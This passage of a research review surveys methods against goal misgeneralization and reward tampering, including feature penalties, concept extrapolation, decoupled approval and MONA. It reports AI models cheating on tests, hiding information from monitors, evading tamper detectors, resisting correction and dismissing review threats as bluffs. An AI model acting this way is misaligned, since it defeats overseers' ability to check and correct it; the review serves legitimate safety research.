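The results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI used invented scenarios, while Anthropic's documents also explained the principles, and Anthropic then trained its models in ways that reinforced the same values. OpenAI's models clearly differed on only two chat tests, one of which was the blackmail test, and there the documents about good behaviour did help. But OpenAI's result is a reason not to assume that a better blackmail score means a better goal in general.

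### Blocking a concept inside the model

Designers can also intervene on the concepts directly. In models that had become broadly misaligned, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found a few internal features that it links to "misaligned personas", including a toxic one. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads because models store features in overlapping form, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their similarity. This similarity plays much the same role as the matrix S in Brown and Young's mazes.

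Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues in 2025, prevents a model from using unwanted concepts as it learns. Researchers find directions in the model's internal activity that represent those concepts and delete them at every training step. The finished model runs without the deletion. On emergent misalignment, the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data. It requires someone to recognise the unwanted concepts in the model's internals.

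Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a milder version that leaves the features in place and penalises their growth. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on bad financial advice and compared it with the original. From the features that had changed most, they kept 20 that passed a causal test: strengthening the feature made the original model misbehave, and reversing the change made the misaligned model behave better. They then fine-tuned the original again with the loss

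L = L_task + λ · Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the activity of feature k, zₖ⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (For features that had weakened, the sign is reversed.)

Ordinary fine-tuning made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with none before. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. A moderate penalty gave a better balance, removing 93% of the misalignment on average across six kinds of bad training data while reducing the model's success at the narrow task by about 4%. The 20 features came from financial advice alone, yet penalising them also worked for health advice and insecure code. Penalising randomly chosen features did not have this effect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better balance between safety and task performance than with inoculation prompting.

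Those results came after one pass through the training data. With further passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers of the network didn't prevent this. A new search found other features in the same layer that could produce the misbehaviour, and penalising those too kept the rate lower. The penalties shifted the bias only temporarily, because the training data still rewarded the same answers and the network learned another way to produce them.

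### Simplicity may favour the grader too

The main objection to relying on inductive bias is that it may favour goals about the feedback process as much as the intended goal. By Langosco and colleagues' criteria, passing the check is an attractive proxy, because a test result is a single yes or no and every training task has one. "What the grader will accept" is also a familiar idea in human text, so a pretrained model already has the concept. Appealing to natural abstractions doesn't answer the objection, because a test result and a person's approval are as natural as a repaired bug.

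Brown and Young's results strengthen the objection, if they carry over to larger systems. In their mazes, a feature shared by successive goals grew stronger and held back new ones. Across a language model's training, the tasks change from maths to code to conversation, but scoring well with the grader is common to all of them. Their experiments couldn't test whether this shared feature would grow stronger in the same way, since no agent had a concept of the grader.

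Simplicity also doesn't determine which link in a causal chain a concept refers to. Paul Christiano shows this in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) with a toy world, a grid of live and dead cells that change by fixed rules. A glider is a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. Scientists who see only the readings from two sensors notice that the second often fires exactly 100 steps after the first. They train a model to predict the readings and want to find how it represents gliders.

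One idea is to look for the simplest explanation, within the model, of why the sensors fire in this pattern. That explanation should involve gliders and leave out rare coincidences. Christiano considers this better than the other penalties his group had tried for finding an honest reporter, but he doesn't think it always works, because the explanation may also include how gliders usually form and so not cover one that forms in an unusual way. He suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, but is unsure whether that can be made to work.

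For the bug-repair agent, the latest common cause of two independent test results is the repair itself, which is the right answer. But if both tests miss the same faults, as the one-minute tests did, the latest common cause is "no fault in the first minute".

### Understanding a goal without adopting it

A capable model may also understand exactly what its designers want and pursue something else. Understanding their intentions is useful for almost any goal, including pleasing a grader, so it is weak evidence that the model acts on those intentions.

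Kutasov and colleagues looked for this problem. Models that could recall more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often, which suggests they had done more than memorise the text. But the models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. Kutasov and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character described in the documents.

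They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. To prevent this, they think developers will have to find a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

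## The view that designers must add information or change the feedback

Some researchers think that no choice of training data or learning algorithm will reliably single out the intended goal. In their view, designers must tell the system more about what they meant, for example by answering a question about a disputed case, or change how the state of the world determines the reward, so that the agent gains nothing by interfering with that process.

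### Asking which goal was meant

Suppose designers train an AI on videos of happy humans, intending it to learn the goal "make humans happy". The goal "make videos of happy humans" fits the same data. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, propose a method for such cases called concept extrapolation. The system generates several goals that fit the data and looks for situations where they conflict. It then asks a person which goal is right, or acts cautiously, in a way that does reasonably well on all of them.

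The result of the cautious option depends heavily on how the system combines the goals. Say the AI has a budget of 100, making one person happy costs 10, and making one video costs 1. An AI that maximises the average of the two counts will spend everything on videos, because they are cheaper. If it maximises log(happy people) + log(videos) instead, it will spend half the budget on each and end up with 5 happy people and 50 videos, because the logarithm falls steeply as either count approaches zero. Half the budget is still wasted on the goal the designers didn't mean, which the AI could have avoided by asking them.

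Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated an old and probably apocryphal story about a tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead. They trained an image classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. It separated the training photographs perfectly but did badly on new, unlabelled ones, where brightness was a poorer guide. Their algorithm then found another classifier that also fitted the training labels and picked out the new photographs on which the two disagreed most. Two photographs were enough to show which classifier was detecting tanks.

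In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested both asking a person about the goal and acting cautiously in the game of that name, where ordinary agents run past the coin. After normal training, their system explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and recorded the first 50 steps in each. It compared these recordings with the training data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent then maximised the average of the two. For another agent, a person chose between two images, each showing what one candidate would reward. This agent then trained for 100,000 more steps with the chosen function as its reward.

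| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: keep moving right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The coin often lies on the way to the end, so even the simple rule collects it more than half the time. Ordinary training raised that rate by less than 4 percentage points, and the person's choice added 16. The last agent also went back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report a score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from a wrong goal and how much from a lack of skill.

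The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it generates its candidates. It also used levels where the coin had moved, so somebody had already created the situations that separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by moving the coin in 2% of training levels, but their agents received the correct reward in those levels. Concept extrapolation needed only recordings and one answer from a person, which could save real effort when rewards are hard to provide.

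### Who can answer the question?

For the bug-repair agent, the candidates might be "the bug is gone" and "the tests pass". A program that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers would satisfy only the second. A programmer who looked at it would say that it doesn't repair the bug, which would rule out "the tests pass".

It would not eliminate the goal "no programmer would find a fault", because a programmer, like Friedl and colleagues' engineer, can't correctly judge the cases where that goal and the intended one differ. The intended goal also has to be among the candidates. If the algorithm produces only "the first tests pass" and "the second tests pass", choosing between them won't help.

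Another difficulty is how to ask the question. Pictures work well for coins and tanks, but a very capable system might find that two of its abstract concepts no longer coincide, and that no picture shows the difference. It would then have to work out how to explain the difference, and an explanation from a system with the wrong goal might be misleading.

A language model can help designers add information or change the feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 to supervise the mouse in the cheese maze. Two-thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 records of the mouse's behaviour and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, its response included the problem that nothing in the training distinguished the cheese from its location. The researchers then put the mouse in mazes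 with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 choose between the resulting runs, and trained a reward model on its choices. They finished training the mouse in the original mazes with this new reward.

Performance with randomly placed cheese improved for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. It didn't improve for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. Even a perfect reward model would not help in that case, because added information helps only if it affects the reward in some situation where the two goals differ.

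### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Designers may still be able to use feedback from evaluators who misunderstand what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. For example, supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for hovering in front of a ball because they thought it was holding the ball. If designers know this, they can treat the reward as evidence that people want the claw to hold the ball.

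In the formal version, λᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in an episode, εᵢ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and wᵢ is how much the evaluator values it:

true value = Σᵢ λᵢ wᵢ
feedback = Σᵢ εᵢ wᵢ

Designers who know the λs and εs can try to solve for the values w from the feedback and then use them to calculate what each episode was really worth.

Lang and Forré give an example with computer code, which we can simplify to two features: whether the code is valid and whether it has a security vulnerability. Suppose an evaluator scores a valid program 2 without noticing its vulnerability. The evaluator believes the program is valid and safe, so the score shows that validity is worth 2 but gives no information about vulnerabilities. A learner might even conclude that they are good. Now suppose the evaluator notices the vulnerability in another valid program and scores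 that program −3. A vulnerability must then be worth −5. Designers can now correct the first program's score from 2 to −3, even though the evaluator never noticed its vulnerability.

Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the features of every possible episode are a weighted combination of features that evaluators have believed they saw. Roughly, evaluators have to notice each kind of problem some of the time, but they can miss some cases. Even the engineer who missed 70% of timing faults would meet this requirement, provided that designers knew which faults the engineer had noticed.

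That condition is hard to meet, because nobody has a list of what an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of two versions of a language model, a capable one that represents what really happened and another that represents what a typical evaluator would think. The second could be the same model told to think like an evaluator, or a less capable version from earlier in its training. Designers would fit the values w to the evaluator version and apply them to the capable one. Lang and Forré haven't tested this, and they call matching the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part. The method also can't help with a kind of fault that no evaluator notices.

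### What preference data have to contain

Even evaluators who understand everything may provide the wrong data. Companies commonly train language models with a reward model that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this prediction as a causal problem, like a medical trial in which the answers are the treatments and the person's choice is the outcome.

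They identify assumptions under which the observed choices reveal what people would choose in new cases. One is that no hidden factor affects both the answers people see and the answers they prefer. Doctors, for instance, may ask technical questions and also like technical answers, so their choices might not show whether other people would like the same answers. Another is overlap, which means that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. If truthful answers always follow the user's instructions too, the data can't show whether people liked the truthfulness or the instruction-following.

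Strong correlations cause problems even when they're imperfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers that differed in truthfulness and instruction-following, with instruction-following counting three times as much as truthfulness. They then tested the models on new answers where the two features were correlated as in training, and on answers where the correlation was negative.

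| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The full dataset is widely used and has a correlation of 0.63, so the worry is realistic. The usual check on new examples of the same kind would hardly reveal the problem, since the accuracy in the middle column barely changes.

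In another experiment, some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. When each group's data contained only its own kind of prompt, the reward models scored just below 55% on the other kind. Mixing the prompts helped all the models. Changes to the network's design also helped, but they could not make up for the missing combinations of objective and prompt type. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend that designers choose what raters compare, instead of collecting whatever users type.

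This is much the same remedy as moving the coin, and it doesn't correct mistakes that all the raters share.

### Trusting some feedback more than the rest

When the bug-repair agent had thorough tests in one environment and thin tests in another, the repaired bug looked like the unstable feature. Designers usually know which tests are better, but a standard search for invariant features doesn't use this knowledge.

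In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a language model with the aim that, if it refuses a harmful request, it will also refuse that request in any other wording, including inside a story or behind a good excuse. They write several prompts for each underlying request or problem. Some are multiple-choice questions or have other strict formats, so a simple rule can check the answer. The rest are open-ended, and another language model judges the answers. The trained model can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

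A common way to enforce invariance is to penalise the variance of the model's loss across kinds of prompt. Take two kinds, with average loss R₁ on checkable prompts and R₂ on open-ended ones. The gradient of the penalty is proportional to

(R₁ − R₂) · (∇R₁ − ∇R₂)

R₁ is usually smaller, because the checkable prompts are easier. Reducing the penalty then pushes R₂ down, as intended, but also pushes R₁ up, so the model can become more consistent by getting worse at the questions where its feedback is reliable.

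Wang and colleagues replace the variance with a one-sided penalty:

Σ (Rₒ − constant copy of R₁)²

The sum runs over the open-ended prompts, each with its own loss Rₒ. The algorithm treats R₁ as a constant here, so the penalty can't train the model to raise it. The penalty changes only the model's behaviour on open-ended prompts, moving it toward the behaviour on checkable ones.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter model each way and tested it on safety prompts built differently from the training prompts. The test prompts were grouped so that each group held all the versions of one request, and the model passed a group only if it handled every version correctly.

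| Training method | Individual prompts correct | Whole groups correct |
|---|---|---|
| No invariance penalty | 73.04% | 13.73% |
| Symmetric penalty | 62.25% | 8.82% |
| Anchored penalty | 88.24% | 60.78% |

The symmetric penalty did much less damage in mathematics, where a rule can check most answers, than in safety. On familiar kinds of prompt, it lowered group accuracy from 64.60% to 60.71% in mathematics and from 71.15% to 35.40% in safety. This supports the explanation that unequal reliability makes the symmetric penalty harmful.

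In a harsher test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a crude rule that gave full reward to any open-ended answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". Models trained with and without the anchor both learned to satisfy the rule. According to a stricter judge, the model without the anchor had learned little beyond satisfying the rule, while the anchored model still behaved safely.

So information about which feedback to trust can make a large difference. But the anchored penalty compares average losses and doesn't check whether the answers agree in substance. The anchors also have to measure the right thing. A model that aims to satisfy its grader would choose the safe option in a multiple-choice question as reliably as one that cares about safety.

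### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

The other proposal is to redesign the feedback so that the agent has no incentive to interfere with it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams, the same kind of graph that Friedl and colleagues used. Influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action through that variable to the reward. In simplified form, three paths matter:

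action → state of the world → reward
action → reward function → reward
action → sensors → observation → reward

Designers want the agent to use only the path through the state of the world. Tampering with the reward function means changing the program that calculates the reward, or corrupting the feedback that trains this program. Tampering with its input means giving the unchanged program false information. The bug-repair agent could edit the scoring program to always return 1, or it could forge the test log that the program reads. Putting the piece of paper between the magic box and the camera is also input tampering.

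Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. It is corrected if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also step on two other squares, one that reverses the sign of the reward for rocks and one that does the same for diamonds. An ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything.

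One redesign has the agent judge its future plans by its current reward function, so changing the function brings no direct benefit. However, a new function would still change what the agent does later. If the agent takes this into account, it protects its current function by avoiding the user, and it collects rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its current function, it has no reason to seek or avoid changes, so it passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. A fix for tampering can therefore make an agent resist correction, depending on whether the agent plans for changes in its own later behavior.

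| Redesign | Incentive it removes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge plans by the current reward function and ignore later changes | Changing the reward function | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions |
| Treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and user feedback as evidence | Corrupting the feedback | An accurate model of how feedback relates to what the user wants |
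| Use the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Corrupting the feedback | Good predictions of what the user would have done |
| Base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations | Falsifying the input | A reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly |

The two middle designs can still give the agent a reason to seek information. This is mostly desirable, but Everitt and colleagues note that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. An agent with the safe-policy design may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

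If reward depended on the agent's beliefs, holding up the piece of paper would gain it nothing, because it would know that the number on the box hadn't changed. But the reward function would then have to locate "the number on the box" within the agent's internal model. Christiano and colleagues' reporter had the same task with the diamond, and no method is guaranteed to work.

These results are theoretical, and a diagram can rule out an incentive only if it includes all the relevant arrows. For example, if other people can see the agent's reward function, the agent might change that function to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward. Code that recognises the tests' inputs arguably involves no tampering, because the test results are accurate but the reward is for the wrong thing.

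### Scoring an action that the agent didn't take

Researchers have tested a redesign called decoupled approval with neural networks. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and the training algorithm uses only that score. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the corrupted score usually belongs to a different action, so training doesn't reinforce the tampering.

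Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, prove this for tampering that adds the same amount c to every score. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) the supervisor's honest score, and π(k) the probability that the policy chooses k. The average training update is

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

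The last term factors into two averages because c depends on the action the agent carried out, which it sampled independently of k. The average of ∇log π(k) is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the tampering term vanishes. In ordinary training, k is the action the agent took, so c depends on k and the term remains.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change it by moving the blocks.

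| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, with no way to tamper with it | 6% | 14.8 |

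Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard training algorithms. An agent with a secure reward is still counted as tampering in 6% of episodes, presumably because it sometimes bumps into the blocks. The detector had worked well on agents that weren't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

Much of the improvement came from approval alone. In these experiments, the supervisor scores each action for its long-term consequences, and the agent considers only the score for its next action. The agent therefore has no reason to create later opportunities to tamper, though it still tampers when it comes across one. Decoupling reduced this tampering further.

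The test favoured the method because the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so its approval was accurate. The proof does not cover tampering that favours particular actions. If an agent persuades its supervisor that a certain kind of patch is excellent, only those patches score higher, and decoupling does not cancel the effect.

### Approving a plan before seeing its results

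Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the idea of far-sighted approval to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses actions for their immediate reward plus all the reward it expects later. A MONA agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only plans whose individual steps look good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to influence later states or rewards.

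The coding task used to test MONA resembles bug repair. The model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes a program that is scored on those tests. It is rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. It earned a high recorded reward, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA was rewarded by the same rules at each step, but the program's score didn't reinforce the earlier choice of tests. It earned less recorded reward but wrote better programs.

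In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the correct decision. The ordinary model learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality hardly ever objected. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality. (Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, and the ordinary model still hid the information. So the monitor probably wasn't what taught it to do so.)

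The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the summaries again conveyed nationality through their tone, because the copy responded to that tone. This limits how much designers can automate, since they can't just run each plan and reward the ones that turn out well.

MONA also limits what the agent can learn. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for them.

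MONA does not single out the intended goal, either. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its next step, so the goal "propose what the overseer will approve" fits its training perfectly. The method also leaves the overseer to catch cheating within a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be easier than catching plans spread over many steps. In the coding task, for example, the model could still write a program that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected outputs.

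## Do trained systems pursue the stable causes of their reward?

The case for redesigning feedback is strongest if agents tend to aim at the feedback itself. But passing a check can predict the bug-repair agent's reward in every environment without becoming the agent's goal. The agent might instead care about working code, or it might have no goal, only coding habits that earned reward in training.

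### Which motives training strengthens

The behavioral selection model is one attempt to predict what trained agents will aim at, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* builds on it. Since training strengthens whatever led to reward, a motive that leads to well-rewarded actions gains influence over the agent's later behavior.

Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model:

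tests passed → reward ← reward-model score
reward → influence after training → long-term power

"Influence after training" means how much a motive affects the agent's behaviour once people are using the agent. To compare motives, we place each on the graph and ask how much influence it would gain if the agent pursued it.

A reward-seeker chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Its motive does as well as possible on this measure, since reward is the only thing in the graph that leads to influence. Wanting influence itself does equally well. So does wanting something further along, such as long-term power, and earning reward in order to get there. (An agent of this last kind is called a schemer.)

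The motive the designers intended usually earns less reward than reward-seeking does. Suppose they want correct code, but 4 of every 100 tests require a wrong answer. An agent that wants correct code passes 96 tests, while a reward-seeker passes all 100 and also writes whatever explanations the reward model scores highest. If the reward were flawless, the agent that wants correct code would score no lower.

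An agent with a mixture of narrow motives can earn as much reward as one that seeks reward itself. For example, an agent that wants to pass tests and to please the reward model, in the right proportions, earns full reward without having any concept of reward. It does worse than a reward-seeker in a new environment where neither motive applies. But if a company uses only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

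Training can favour the pursuit of even a by-product of reward, such as the line that each reward adds to the dashboard. An agent whose goal is more lines will pass tests to get them, and training will strengthen that goal. Once the agent can write on the dashboard directly, it can add lines without earning reward, and training stops favouring the goal.

The graph alone isn't enough to predict what an agent will learn to want, because some motives are easier to learn than others. Agents also often finish training without ever trying a form of cheating that would have been rewarded. Redwood Research adds that a schemer has to keep track of why it wants reward, and that training may erode this extra reasoning because it never affects how the agent acts during training. This would leave an agent that wants reward for its own sake, or something close to it.

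### Reward, return and influence

Redwood Research calls agents of this broader kind fitness-seekers. It argues that the total reward for an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, is not the only thing they might want. In basic reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, an action followed by rewards of 1, 0 and 10 has a return of 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1. Return screens off reward, meaning that once we know an action's return, knowing the individual rewards doesn't help us predict how much training will strengthen the action. The argument that favored the passed check over the repaired bug therefore also favors return over reward.

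Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case, an agent that cares about the return on its current action behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode's reward. The two behave differently when designers score steps separately, as Farquhar and colleagues do with MONA. An agent that wants the largest total might then accept a low score now to make cheating easier later, while one that cares only about its current action's return has no reason to.

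Other fitness-seekers might want influence after training and give up reward to get it. If such an agent expects the developers to remove it for cheating, it will behave well while they are watching. Redwood Research worries that developers who keep training against visible reward-seeking may produce such an agent.

### The case that reward only builds habits

The main opposing view is that reward is not the optimization target. Reward shapes an agent, but the agent need not pursue it. When the bug-repair agent earns its first rewards, its network is processing error messages and lines of code, and training strengthens those computations. Suppose the agent later discovers that it could edit the scoring program. Doing so would earn reward and make it more likely to edit scoring programs in future, but nothing in its training so far has made such an edit attractive.

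On this view, the selection argument would also show that a trained system wants everything that always accompanies reward, such as repaired bugs, because training that selects for reward selects equally for those things. The comparison with evolution suggests that selecting for something need not produce an agent that wants it.

Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy don't help the selection argument either, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action, which real agents don't do. A drug may be intensely rewarding, but that doesn't draw in someone who has never taken it. An agent that already cares about working code even has a reason to avoid situations that would make it care only about its score.

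This argument is weaker for language models, as its supporters have acknowledged. Unlike a game-playing agent, a pretrained language model can think "the grader will probably check this" from the start of reinforcement learning, and training will strengthen that thought whenever it increases reward.

A simple model shows what its growth depends on. Suppose an agent thinks about its grader in a fraction p of its attempts, and earns an average reward of a when it does and b when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

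p·a + (1 − p)·b

Let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and b = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), where z and y are numbers that training adjusts. Training changes each in proportion to the slope of the expected reward:

slope for z = p(1 − p)(a − b)
slope for y = (1 − p) · b(1 − b)

If p is 1%, a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, the slopes are about 0.005 and 0.21, so in a single environment the push to improve ordinary skill is 42 times as strong as the push to think about the grader. But suppose thinking about the grader carries over to every environment, while ordinary skill has to be learned separately in each. The pushes on z then add up, so with more than 42 environments the push to think about the grader is stronger, at least initially. If p starts at 0.1%, this takes more than 420 environments.

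Researchers have simulated more elaborate versions and found the same pattern. If it holds in real systems, varied training has a drawback, because it removes accidental goals like the one in CoinRun but encourages a goal that is useful everywhere. The result depends on assuming that thinking about the grader helps and transfers well.

Another objection to both sides is that a capable system might change its own goals by reflecting on them or by sharing notes with other copies of itself. The behavioral selection model leaves this out, and its author acknowledged in 2026 that reflection might be the main source of AI motives. Redwood Research doubts that fitness-seeking would survive much reflection, partly because it is unclear what "reward" would mean to an AI with full control of its own reward process.

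### What cheating does and doesn't show

Models do cheat on tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. But we would expect an agent that has the goal of passing tests to cheat on them, whether or not it also pursues the reward that follows.

Tampering with the reward itself would be better evidence, but it seems to be much rarer. In the experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, models edited their reward function in well under 1% of trials, which doesn't suggest that they generally pursued reward. Stronger evidence would be a model that reliably chose reward over finishing the task when it could have only one, across many kinds of work and without instructions to maximise reward.

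### A habit of choosing A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, describe a case that looks like pure habit. They turned maths word problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on 1,266 of them. For some models the right answer was always option A, and for others its position varied. Every reward was correct, but for the first group, choosing A earned as much as solving the problem.

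They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers in random positions. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 67% after the varied training. After the always-A training, it scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose A 94% of the time, so size alone does not reliably protect against it.

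Some models could still do the maths. In one answer, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but chose A. A language model judged that 66% of this model's answers had sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked only for the correct number in the reasoning.

The same behaviour appeared well outside maths. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. The 1.5-billion-parameter model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, but never when the options were swapped, so it had learned to choose based on position rather than to favour violence.

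A reward-seeker might also choose A if it expected graders always to mark A as correct. But it should then have stopped favouring A after 200 further training steps with the answers in varied positions, and the model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A. Habit is the more natural explanation, though the model may have taken the new pattern to apply only to maths. The researchers could check by convincing it that the grader now rewards option D for all questions. A reward-seeker would switch to D, while a model acting from habit would keep choosing A.

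### Models that reason about their graders

Larger models often reason explicitly about how someone will score their work. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied versions of its o3 model saved during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. The paper defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, such as hidden tests the task doesn't mention. Metagaming became more common during training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. It also increased in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

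In one transcript, the model wrote in its reasoning that "we only care about grade for this conversation." But OpenAI says the reasons for the model's misaligned actions can't be read directly from its reasoning. A model can also think about its grader without aiming to please it, just as an honest taxpayer can think about audits.

Safety training reduced metagaming unevenly. Between the late version and the released o3, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. OpenAI is unsure whether the large drop occurred because the model acquired better motives or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

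*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests whether the same model acts on such thoughts. The model is told to output one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn reward. Later versions of the model followed the hint more often than earlier ones. The same increase occurred when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss". A general habit of obeying hints would not explain this difference.

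The late version sometimes still followed the hint even when the researchers explained in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned. It could also decode the hint when they wrote it in a very obscure programming language. When they threatened in the prompt to have a human review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff.

This looks like pursuit of a score, but the model may have thought the test's designers wanted it to follow the hint. If it did want the score, it is unclear whether it wanted it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Researchers commenting on the results disagreed about this. One thought a schemer would not reveal itself with such an obvious hack, and another replied that a schemer might correctly expect no serious consequences.

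### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A prompt that mentions the grader can make a model suspect a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid this by changing the model's beliefs before the test. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write ordinary code, and the measure is

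R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The documents never describe AI models following these preferences, so the copies can't simply imitate what they have read.

The grader and users have to conflict in this experiment because, when the researchers changed models' beliefs about only one party, the models tended to assume that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It then used comprehensions because it concluded that the leaders would want to comply.

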